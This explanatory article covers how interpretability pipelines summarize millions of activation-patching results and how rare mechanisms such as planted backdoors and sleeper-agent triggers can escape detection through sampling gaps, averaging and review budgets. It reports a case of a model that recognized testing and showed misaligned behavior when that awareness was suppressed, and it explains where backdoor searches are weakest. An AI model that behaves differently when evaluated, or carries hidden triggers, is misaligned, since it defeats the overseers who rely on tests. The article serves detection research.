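# Summarizing millions of interventions on a language model without losing rare, safety-relevant mechanisms

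## What is being summarized, and how a rare mechanism can disappear

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called activations. Training tunes the arithmetic automatically, so even the people who built a model usually cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the inside of the network. One of their main experimental tools is the intervention, in which they change some activations while the model runs and record what happens to the output.

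A person can read the results of a few hundred interventions, but pipelines can now produce millions, so people read a summary instead. A summary here is any shorter record used in place of the full results, such as a column of averages, a set of clusters or a paragraph written by another language model. A mechanism can matter a great deal for safety and still act on very few inputs, so a summary can omit it and still be accurate about nearly everything the model does.

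### One intervention and its effect

A capable model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers can intervene on parts of the model called components. A component may be an attention head, which moves information from one token's position to another, or an MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position. It may also be a feature, which is a direction in activation space learned by a separate method.

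The most common intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, say, one MLP layer, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites that layer's output with the saved one. If the scores shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are English sentences about where something is, so the comparison doesn't show what the layer does to handle English or statements about places.

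Researchers can also ablate (remove) an activation by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. This is blunter, since the output may change if the component mattered for anything at all. Or they can steer the model by adding something to the activation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a case involving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model had shown no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being evaluated, it showed misaligned behavior at a rate of roughly 8%.

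The effect of an intervention is the change it makes in some measure of the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write it as a difference between two runs on the same input. For component c, input x and measure m:

effect(c, x) = m(x) − m(x with c changed)

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model computes for a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is one answer's logit minus another's, here Rome minus Paris, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds between them. In an invented example, the model gives Rome a probability of 0.90 and Paris 0.05, so the odds are 18 to 1 and the logit difference is 2.9. After the patch, Rome has 0.50 and Paris 0.45, and the logit difference is 0.1. The effect is 2.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A change of one nat multiplies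 or divides the odds by about 2.7.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the model's whole distribution over tokens before the intervention, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln[P(t) / Q(t)], with the sum running over every token t

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so researchers can use it as the size of the effect. In the invented example, it is 0.42 nats if the remaining 0.05 of probability is distributed as before.

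If an intervention lowered the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" by the same amount and raised that of a third word, the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" would stay the same, but KL divergence would detect the change. This matters in a search for hidden behavior, where nobody knows beforehand which two words to compare. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that KL divergence also picks up plenty of irrelevant variation. When measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. That preference suits tasks with a known right answer, and they call KL divergence a good choice for comparing full outputs. They also advise computing several measures, which takes little computation compared with running the model.

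The direction of a patch can determine whether an effect appears. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a behavior. Knocking out one changes nothing, because the other is still enough, but copying an active one into a run without the behavior makes it appear. If the behavior needs both components, knocking out either breaks it, and copying in only one does nothing. Real models contain such backups, though they seem to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A fully redundant mechanism could be missing from a table of single knock-outs even before the table is summarized.

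### Five steps from inputs to report

A study of a whole model repeats the experiment many times and then boils the results down. The work falls into five steps.

1. Choose the inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used 145 pairs of prompts to study how a model recalls facts. For a task in which the model must work out who received an object, they used 500 prompts.
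2. Intervene. Change one component at a time on each input and record the effect. In research practice, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a plain-language account of these methods, an experiment sweeps across layers, token positions and prompt pairs. The result is a table with a row for each component and a column for each input.
3. Aggregate over inputs. Collapse each row of the table, usually to its mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a component's average effect on a behavior in this way, and explain that researchers aggregate to reduce "example-specific noise".
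4. Compress. Cluster the components, project the results onto a few dimensions, or re-express the activations as learned features. Barez and colleagues note that maps of how features influence one another can have so many nodes and edges that people must prune or cluster them before the maps make sense.
5. Report. Turn what is left into plots, a ranked list or a written description.

Pipelines order the middle steps differently, and some merge them. But in all of them, each step works only with what earlier steps passed on, so a case dropped at step 3 cannot return at step 5 unless someone kept the original table.

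### Why nobody reads the table

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping all results in one big table, with a row per experiment and a column per measure, and making many plots from it. This is good advice for a few thousand experiments, but a person who spent one second on each of ten million effects would need about 350 eight-hour days.

Tables of intervention results used to be small because they took so much computation to produce. An exact intervention typically needs its own run of the model, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that doing this for every component can be impractical in large models, on long texts, or when the components are learned features. Approximations now avoid much of this computation, which makes the results much easier to produce but no easier to interpret. One of them, edge attribution patching, estimates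 the effect of changing every connection between components from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes gradients. It assumes that the output responds linearly to each change, and Barez and colleagues caution that the scores may miss nonlinear effects. They could therefore miss a mechanism that switches on abruptly.

In December 2025 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt proposed training AI assistants to interpret neural networks. Developers would use a large amount of data to train an assistant on a task it could do well only if it had learned something important about a network's internal structure. Examples include predicting the results of interventions and finding the neurons whose removal turns a given behavior off. Developers would also build the assistant so that people can access what it has learned. For instance, they might force the information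 through a narrow channel that a person can inspect, as Predictive Concept Decoders do with short lists of concepts. The aim is for the assistant to improve with more computing power and data.

Steinhardt was replying to two essays that propose different aims for the field. Nanda, writing for the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced that the team had turned away from near-complete reverse engineering after disappointing progress. The team would instead judge its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a safety goal. Nanda lists self-repair, the backup behavior described above, as one obstacle to reverse engineering because it keeps interventions from giving clean information. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao compares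 it to moving from print statements to a real debugger, and expects such knowledge to hold up better when models change. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests.

Steinhardt argues that the pragmatic camp underrates how much networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious program is indirect and may be impossible. A trained assistant could in principle absorb the detail and still answer a practical question. One commenter on Gao's essay objected that AI systems inherit much of the detail of the world, and no human can hold all of it in mind. If that is right, as it almost certainly is for a large model, people will always be working from a summary, whichever of the three positions prevails.

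*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a working version of Steinhardt's example task. It trains language models to predict whether patching activations between a pair of factual sentences will change the most likely answer. All the trained explainers beat their untrained versions, which mostly guessed at random, and the best explainer of Qwen3-8B was Qwen3-8B itself. The data was sampled so that changed and unchanged answers came up equally often. Nobody can balance a dataset that way for an unknown trigger, and an assistant that was wrong about one backdoor and right about everything else would still have a nearly perfect average score.

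### Rare mechanisms and the three ways to lose one

A rare mechanism is a computation that strongly affects a model's output on a very small share of inputs and hardly affects it on the rest. The kind that most concerns safety researchers is the backdoor, a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker might plant a backdoor by tampering with training data. Researchers also plant backdoors so that they have a known target to search for. A sleeper agent is a model they have trained to behave well until the trigger appears and then behave harmfully.

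The trigger rate is the share of inputs in a given set that contain the trigger, so it depends on the set as well as the backdoor. The same trigger could have a rate of zero in a company's test prompts and close to one in the messages of an attacker who knows the phrase.

Rare mechanisms need not be malicious. A circuit is the group of connected components that researchers identify as producing a behavior. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behavior, and that components outside it may handle edge cases.

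In a hypothetical experiment, someone intervenes on 1,000 components, one at a time, on each of 10,000 prompts, and records the 10 million effects as changes in a logit difference. Five of the prompts (0.05%) contain the trigger for a backdoor, which one component drives. On those five prompts, that component's effect is 6 nats, enough to change the odds between two answers by a factor of about 400. All the other effects are noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats.

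| | 5 prompts with the trigger | 9,995 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor's component | 6 nats on each (5 effects) | noise (9,995 effects) |
| The other 999 components | noise (4,995 effects) | noise (9,985,005 effects) |

Real tables are messier. Ordinary mechanisms leave large effects all over them, and a rare one has to stand out against those as well.

The pipeline can still lose the backdoor in three ways. First, the sample may not include the trigger. If the 10,000 prompts had not included the five that contain it, the whole table would be noise, and no analysis of it could have revealed the backdoor. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching supports no claims about behavior outside the prompts used, so the only way to address this is to run other inputs.

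The pipeline can also lose the five large effects while shortening a table that contains them. This can happen through averaging, a projection that keeps only the most common patterns, or a written description that covers the typical case. Often the step is reasonable for its original purpose. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports a patching score averaged over all samples, which suits a question about what models usually do. Someone looking for exceptions needs a different statistic or a separate record of the extremes. Anyone who still has the raw table can recover the lost effects.

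The effects can also survive into the report without anyone looking at them. Every team has a review budget, which is the number of flagged items that people or a trusted process can examine. If a pipeline flags 20,000 entries as unusual and the team can open 200, the backdoor's five entries may well be among the 19,800 left unopened. Barez and colleagues raise a similar concern that the comprehensive output of automated interpretability may be hard for humans to inspect and verify. Solving this problem requires a better ranking or a larger review budget, since more prompts or less aggressive averaging would not help.

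A reader can't distinguish the three failures from the final report alone, because in each case it contains no sign of a backdoor. To tell them apart, researchers need to test a model with a known trigger and check whether the trigger was among the inputs, whether its effects appeared in the table and then in the summary, and whether a reviewer ever looked at them.

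## Choosing the inputs, and estimating what sampling will miss

If a trigger is missing from the prompts, no later step can find it, including any method trained on those prompts. For example, a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent activations as a few active features, can't learn a feature for a trigger missing from its training text. The first step in a search is therefore to decide how many inputs it needs and which ones.

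### How many prompts it takes to see a trigger

Suppose a team draws n prompts independently at random from a population in which a share p contains the trigger. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, and

P(at least one trigger) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). That falls to 0.05 when np is about 3, so the team needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

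| Trigger rate | Chance that 10,000 prompts include the trigger | Prompts for a 95% chance | Interventions, with 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 300 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million | 3 billion |

At a rate of one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 prompts misses the trigger about 90% of the time. At one in a million the team needs 3 million prompts, and changing 1,000 components one at a time on each of them takes 3 billion interventions. Even then it may see the trigger only once, and a single strange prompt is easy to dismiss as a glitch. To see at least five triggered prompts with the same confidence, the team would need about 9/p. (Estimating a high percentile of the effects runs into a similar bound.)

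Conversely, if n random prompts contain no trigger, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. A sample the size of Zhang and Nanda's 145 factual pairs could rule out only triggers more common than about 2%. This bound assumes independent draws, and 10,000 prompts generated from 50 templates may provide little more information than 50 independent ones. It also assumes that somebody would recognize a triggered prompt.

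If the trigger never occurs in the population, p is zero and no sample is large enough. For models that behave well only when they seem to be in training, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest specifying an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. But that probability may be tiny. The small models in their experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If a trigger were three particular tokens at a fixed place in the prompt, and every token were equally likely, p would be about 9 in a quadrillion and 3/p would be about 340 trillion prompts.

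### Choosing prompts on purpose

In stratified sampling, a team divides the inputs into groups, such as programming languages or types of customer, and draws many from each, however small its share of ordinary traffic. Suppose a trigger has an overall rate of one in a million but appears only in a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Within that group the rate is one in 1,000, so 3,000 prompts from it are enough. A team that doesn't know which group contains the trigger could take 3,000 prompts from each of 100 groups, or 300,000 in all, which is a tenth of the 3 million that random sampling needs.

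The saving depends on the trigger being concentrated in one of the groups. If it were spread evenly, the same 300,000 prompts would have only a 26% chance of including it. The sample also no longer resembles real traffic, so estimating an overall rate requires weighting each group by its share of that traffic.

A team can also build contrasting prompts, such as pairs identical except for the date, the user's name or the presence of an odd string. If a component has a large effect on only one prompt of a pair, the difference between the prompts is a candidate trigger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used deliberate variety of this kind to study outputs. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set up an assistant) covering many domains and personalities, then checked which ones made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more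 likely to choose a power-seeking answer.

Some of the budget should also go to varying the wording of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing one phrasing per idea is therefore a weak test. But deliberate selection covers only triggers that resemble something the team thought of, and an attacker can choose a trigger because the team is unlikely to have thought of it. It therefore makes sense to keep a random sample alongside the designed one.

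### Cheap estimates first, exact interventions second

Once the team has its prompts, the compute required depends on the number of components. Exact patching needs a forward pass for every combination of prompt and component, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. When the components are small, even one prompt requires too many passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component and counts 2.7 billion of them for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, an older Google DeepMind model.

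Attribution patching makes the same kind of gradient estimate as edge attribution patching, but for components instead of the connections between them. A gradient measures how fast the output measure m would change if a component's activation changed slightly. If a is the component's activation on the prompt and a′ is the value to patch in, then

effect(c, x) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

At three passes per prompt, 3 million prompts take 9 million passes in place of 3 billion.

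Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect, then patch them exactly from the top down. Overestimates do little harm because the exact patch corrects them, but a component whose effect is underestimated may rank too low to be patched at all. False negatives therefore matter much more than false positives, and the paper identifies two common causes of them.

Saturation can make a straight-line estimate of a patch's effect far too small. Attention heads convert scores into weights between 0 and 1, using a function that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a score of 8 gives a weight of 0.9997, and a patch lowers the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12. The true drop is 0.88. The slope at 8 is about 0.0003, so a straight-line estimate gives a drop of about 0.003, which is more than 250 times too small. The same error could hide a backdoor that switches on abruptly.

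The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have the opposite sign. If the direct effect is +5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10%, as −4.95, shrinks the estimated total to 0.05, a tenth of its true value.

The improved method, AtP*, addresses both problems. For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all heads combined. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the right layer removes one of the effects that cancel, so the component gets a larger estimate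 in at least some of the passes.

In tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, AtP* found the most important components with less compute than any of the alternatives that didn't use gradients. The remedy for cancellation helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They recommend the full method only for single pairs of prompts. Someone looking for rare mechanisms cares about individual prompts, and so has reason to use the full method despite the extra compute.

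### Checking what the shortlist left out

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check on everything outside the shortlist. They repeatedly patch random subsets of components, with all the components in a subset patched at the same time. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average for those that don't. If components don't interact much, the difference estimates that component's own effect. A significance test then gives an upper bound on the effects that were missed, for example that with 99% confidence no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above a certain size.

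The test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold, though they suggest that resampling the data may be more reliable. Across a large set of prompts, a rare mechanism almost inevitably violates the assumption, because its effect is near zero on nearly all of them and very large on a few. The test also uses randomly drawn prompts, so it may never include one that triggers the mechanism.

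Using the check or the ranking on a whole set of prompts can miss rare mechanisms, because Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as its average effect. They point out that a component with a significant effect on only one prompt will not count as important, and they saw a few such cases, including components that responded only to a particular name. They leave it to the user to decide whether that is acceptable. It isn't acceptable in a search for backdoors, and the remedy is to make a shortlist and run the check separately for each prompt, which takes considerably more computation.

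Work since 2024 has mostly tried to make the estimates more accurate. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from another method of tracing a network's output back through its layers, and takes a similar amount of computation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes another approach, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the two prompts so that a near-zero gradient at one of them affects the estimate less.

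Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature at the patched component had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network, and correcting for it alone made the estimates worse. They instead add a second-order term for the whole network, which needs one more backward pass. They also use the size of that term relative to the original estimate as a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct.

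In the attention example, with the weight itself as the measure, the second-order term raises the predicted drop only from 0.003 to 0.02, because the curve is so flat at the starting point. But the reliability score is 5, so the component would be flagged. Zhang and Wang also have a version that divides the patch into smaller steps and corrects each one. With five steps, it predicts a drop of 0.95, close to the true 0.88.

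The errors in real models can be large enough to hide an important component. In Zhang and Wang's test, one attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A team that verified only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use part of the computing budget to measure the errors in the estimates. On a given prompt, they group the components by estimated effect and patch a few from each group exactly. They then shift all the unmeasured estimates by the median error and use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The sample has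 to be representative. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from some prompts and applying it to others. This removed 75–79% of the error in the average effects for factual completions, but increased it by 52% in another task on one model. The method relies on a component's error being similar across prompts, and a component that drives a backdoor probably has a very different error when the trigger is present. They also report that a lower average error need not mean better recall of the ten largest effects, which is a more relevant measure when searching for rare mechanisms.

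### Estimating events too rare to sample

Better prompts and interventions that take less compute might extend a search to events a few orders of magnitude rarer. For anything rarer than that, researchers have to estimate its frequency from runs in which it mostly doesn't happen. They have developed methods for this mainly to study rare outputs.

Wu and Hilton define the basic problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs. Sampling n inputs works when this probability is well above 1/n. When it is far below 1/n, the samples almost always contain no hits and give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or one in a hundred quintillion.

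They tested alternatives on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight artificial input distributions such as random hexadecimal strings and shuffled English words. The property was that a particular token was the model's top choice. They picked tokens for which the probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, based on about 4.3 billion samples per distribution. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls.

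Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the event more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution, each hit counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

P(event) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[event occurs on x]

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and sampling from a different input distribution, q, raises it to one in ten by making every triggering input 100,000 times as likely. Then 1,000 samples from q give about 100 hits, each with a weight of 0.00001. The weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 samples recovers the original probability of about one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to construct q, favoring input tokens that raised the score of the target token.

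But the samples drawn from q must include inputs that cause the event, or the estimate will be zero. Wu and Hilton note that this makes the task at least as hard as searching for an adversarial input. Their extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A long secret passphrase is similarly hard to find, since getting most of it right may produce no visible change for a gradient to follow.

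Activation extrapolation avoids the search by fitting a distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs and calculating how much of it lies in the region that would produce the event. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

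Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Extrapolation probably wouldn't help much with a backdoor, because it extends patterns from ordinary activations, and a mechanism that stays off for all ordinary inputs may leave no pattern in those activations to extend.

Importance sampling has since worked on larger models for a somewhat different question. Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model's random sampling would produce a harmful answer. A single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Angell and colleagues used the model with its activations steered toward harmful answers as q, then reweighted the results. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples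 than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method can measure how rarely a known request produces a harmful answer, but it can't find new requests that would do so.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score, s, that rises as the event gets closer, such as the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K means that the event has occurred,

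P(event) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1))

A one-in-a-million event can become six steps of one in ten:

1. Draw 1,000 samples and set the first threshold so that 100 of them pass.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it back below the threshold.
4. Set the next threshold so that 100 of the new samples pass, and repeat until six rounds have reached the event.

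Multiplying the six steps' estimates of 0.1 gives a final estimate of one in a million. This takes 6,000 samples, plus the computation for the random changes, whereas direct sampling would need about a million samples to expect a single hit. But errors also multiply, so if every step came out at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the final estimate would be about a quarter of the true value.

This works only if the score rises gradually. If a backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, a prompt with half of it may score no higher than any other prompt, leaving no intermediate thresholds to guide the sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to generated text, periodically moving the sampling budget toward partial answers that look likelier to end in the rare event. This method also needs partial progress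 to be visible. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates on small and modern large models.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to a model's final activations instead of its input text. It uses Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with the same small models and the same probability range of one in a billion to one in 100,000. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more between tokens.

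Which method came out best depended on how the scoring punished underestimates. One common score, the Itakura–Saito loss, depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Under this kind of loss, QLD beat splitting because it tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model.

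Estimates of zero also help explain why importance sampling looked better in 2024. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice, and they score the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero.

In a backdoor search, missing a real mechanism is usually worse than a false alarm, so a method that tends to overestimate is preferable, but only to a point, because overestimates use up the review budget. All of these results also come from models with at most four layers and a single output token. The reference values themselves are imprecise for the rarest events, since a one-in-a-billion event is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Splitting may also reach activations that no actual text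 could produce.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ask how bad the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than anyone tested. For each test request, they measure an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted behavior. They then transform that probability, P, into a score:

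ψ = −ln(−ln P)

Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard forms. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is approximately linear in ψ when ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

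In an invented example with 1,000 test requests, the 1-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the 1-in-1,000 request has 0.1%. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 when rarity increases tenfold. If it rises by the same amount for each of the next two tenfold increases, the 1-in-100,000 request has a score of −1.36, or an elicitation probability of about 2%.

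They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large.

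The forecast relies on only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test set. They also note that the set may be too small to reach the true extreme tail, and they didn't test what happens when deployment requests come from a different distribution. A backdoor could make the forecast wrong even without such a shift. Suppose that in the invented example one request in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes the behavior 95% likely. A test set of 1,000 requests would lack the trigger 99% of the time, and extrapolating the line would still give 2%. The ten highest scores would come from ordinary requests that happened to elicit the behavior relatively well, while the real worst case would come from a separate mechanism, so fitting the line more carefully would not reveal that the tail changes shape beyond the last data point.

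### From rare outputs to rare effects

These methods estimate how often a model produces a rare output, but a pipeline that summarizes interventions needs to know how often an intervention has a rare, large effect. Wu and Hilton's definition covers this in principle, because the yes-or-no property could be "removing this component changes the output by more than 3 nats". A team could then use the effect size as the score for multilevel splitting, or fit a Gumbel tail to a component's ten largest effects.

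It is unclear whether this extension would work. Each sample would need at least two runs of the model, one with the intervention and one without, and researchers would have to repeat the procedure for every component. Nobody has shown that a component's largest effects follow a Gumbel tail, and self-repair in the network could hide some of those effects. The extension needs its own test on a model with a planted backdoor and a known trigger rate. Researchers would use prompts without the trigger to estimate how often large effects occur, then compare that estimate with the frequency they measure when they include prompts with the trigger.

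## Averaging the results over inputs

A pipeline that replaces each row of its table of effects with the row's mean over prompts smooths out the quirks of individual prompts, but it also dilutes the effect of a backdoor that acts on only a few of them.

### Faithfulness scores are averages

Researchers also average when they judge a finished explanation. They test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and comparing what remains with the full model. The closeness of the match is called faithfulness. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define it as an expectation over a dataset D of prompts x and correct answers y:

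faithfulness(M, C) = E[F(M, C, x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F measures how much they disagree on one example. F could be the absolute gap between their logit differences, in which case a lower score means a more faithful circuit.

Suppose a circuit matches the model exactly on 9,995 prompts and is off by 6 nats on the five that contain the backdoor trigger. Its average error is 5 × 6 / 10,000 = 0.003 nats, which most researchers would call excellent, even though the circuit leaves out the backdoor.

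Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use a ratio instead:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If the full model averages 3 nats and the disabled model averages 0, a circuit that falls short by 6 nats on the five triggered prompts scores 0.999.

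One of the tests that Shi and colleagues propose checks whether the circuit and the model each outperform the other on about half of the examples. All four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers failed it, so it is a demanding test of typical behavior. But it counts wins without measuring their size, so five catastrophic failures in 10,000 prompts can change the win rate by at most 0.05 percentage points.

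### Reducing a row to one number

The backdoor's component in the hypothetical table has five effects of 6 nats among 10,000, so its mean is also about 0.003 nats. If the components that do ordinary work have means of 0.01 to 0.5 nats, they all rank above it. Even if the other 999 components were all idle, it would barely stand out. The mean of 10,000 noisy values with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats has a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, so one or two of the idle components would reach 0.003 nats by chance.

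The table below compares the mean with other statistics, all in nats. The busy component has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. This ratio is realistic, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the standard deviation of exact effects across prompts in GPT-2 small was often close to half the mean. The last column adds a single faulty value of 8 to an idle component.

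| Statistic | Idle component | Backdoor's component | Busy component | Idle, with one faulty value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 99.9th percentile (10th-largest value) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| 99.96th percentile (4th-largest value) | 0.34 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Mean of the ten largest | 0.33 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Maximum | 0.39 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 8.0 |

A percentile shows a backdoor's effect only if it lies beyond one minus the trigger rate. If the trigger makes five of 10,000 values large, a rate of 0.05%, the percentile must be beyond the 99.95th. The 99.9th percentile is the tenth-largest value, so it misses all five.

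The percentile also needs some margin, because the number of triggered prompts varies between random samples. When the expected number is five, about a quarter of samples contain three or fewer, and in those samples the 99.96th percentile is noise again. Nobody knows the trigger rate in advance, so no percentile is a safe choice.

The maximum reveals a trigger however rare it is, provided that the sample includes it at least once. But one faulty value can put an idle component at the top of the ranking. The mean of the ten largest values, or tail mean, is a compromise that ranks the backdoor's component first and the idle component well below it. The tail mean can still dilute a rare effect. If the sample had only one triggered prompt, the backdoor's tail mean would be 0.9, below that of the busy component.

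Dividing by a component's own standard deviation helps distinguish the backdoor from busy components. The backdoor's maximum is about 36 standard deviations above its mean, compared with about 4 for the busy component. This doesn't help distinguish the backdoor from faulty values, which are just as far out. Repeating the intervention on the same prompt, preferably with a different replacement activation, shows whether a single huge effect in a row is real.

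### Effects that cancel

A mean can also hide effects that are neither small nor rare. If removing a component raises the logit difference by 2 nats on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its mean effect is zero. Shi and colleagues avoid this when they measure how much a connection matters to a circuit, because they average the absolute change:

δ(e, C) = E|s(C(x), y) − s(C without e (x), y)|

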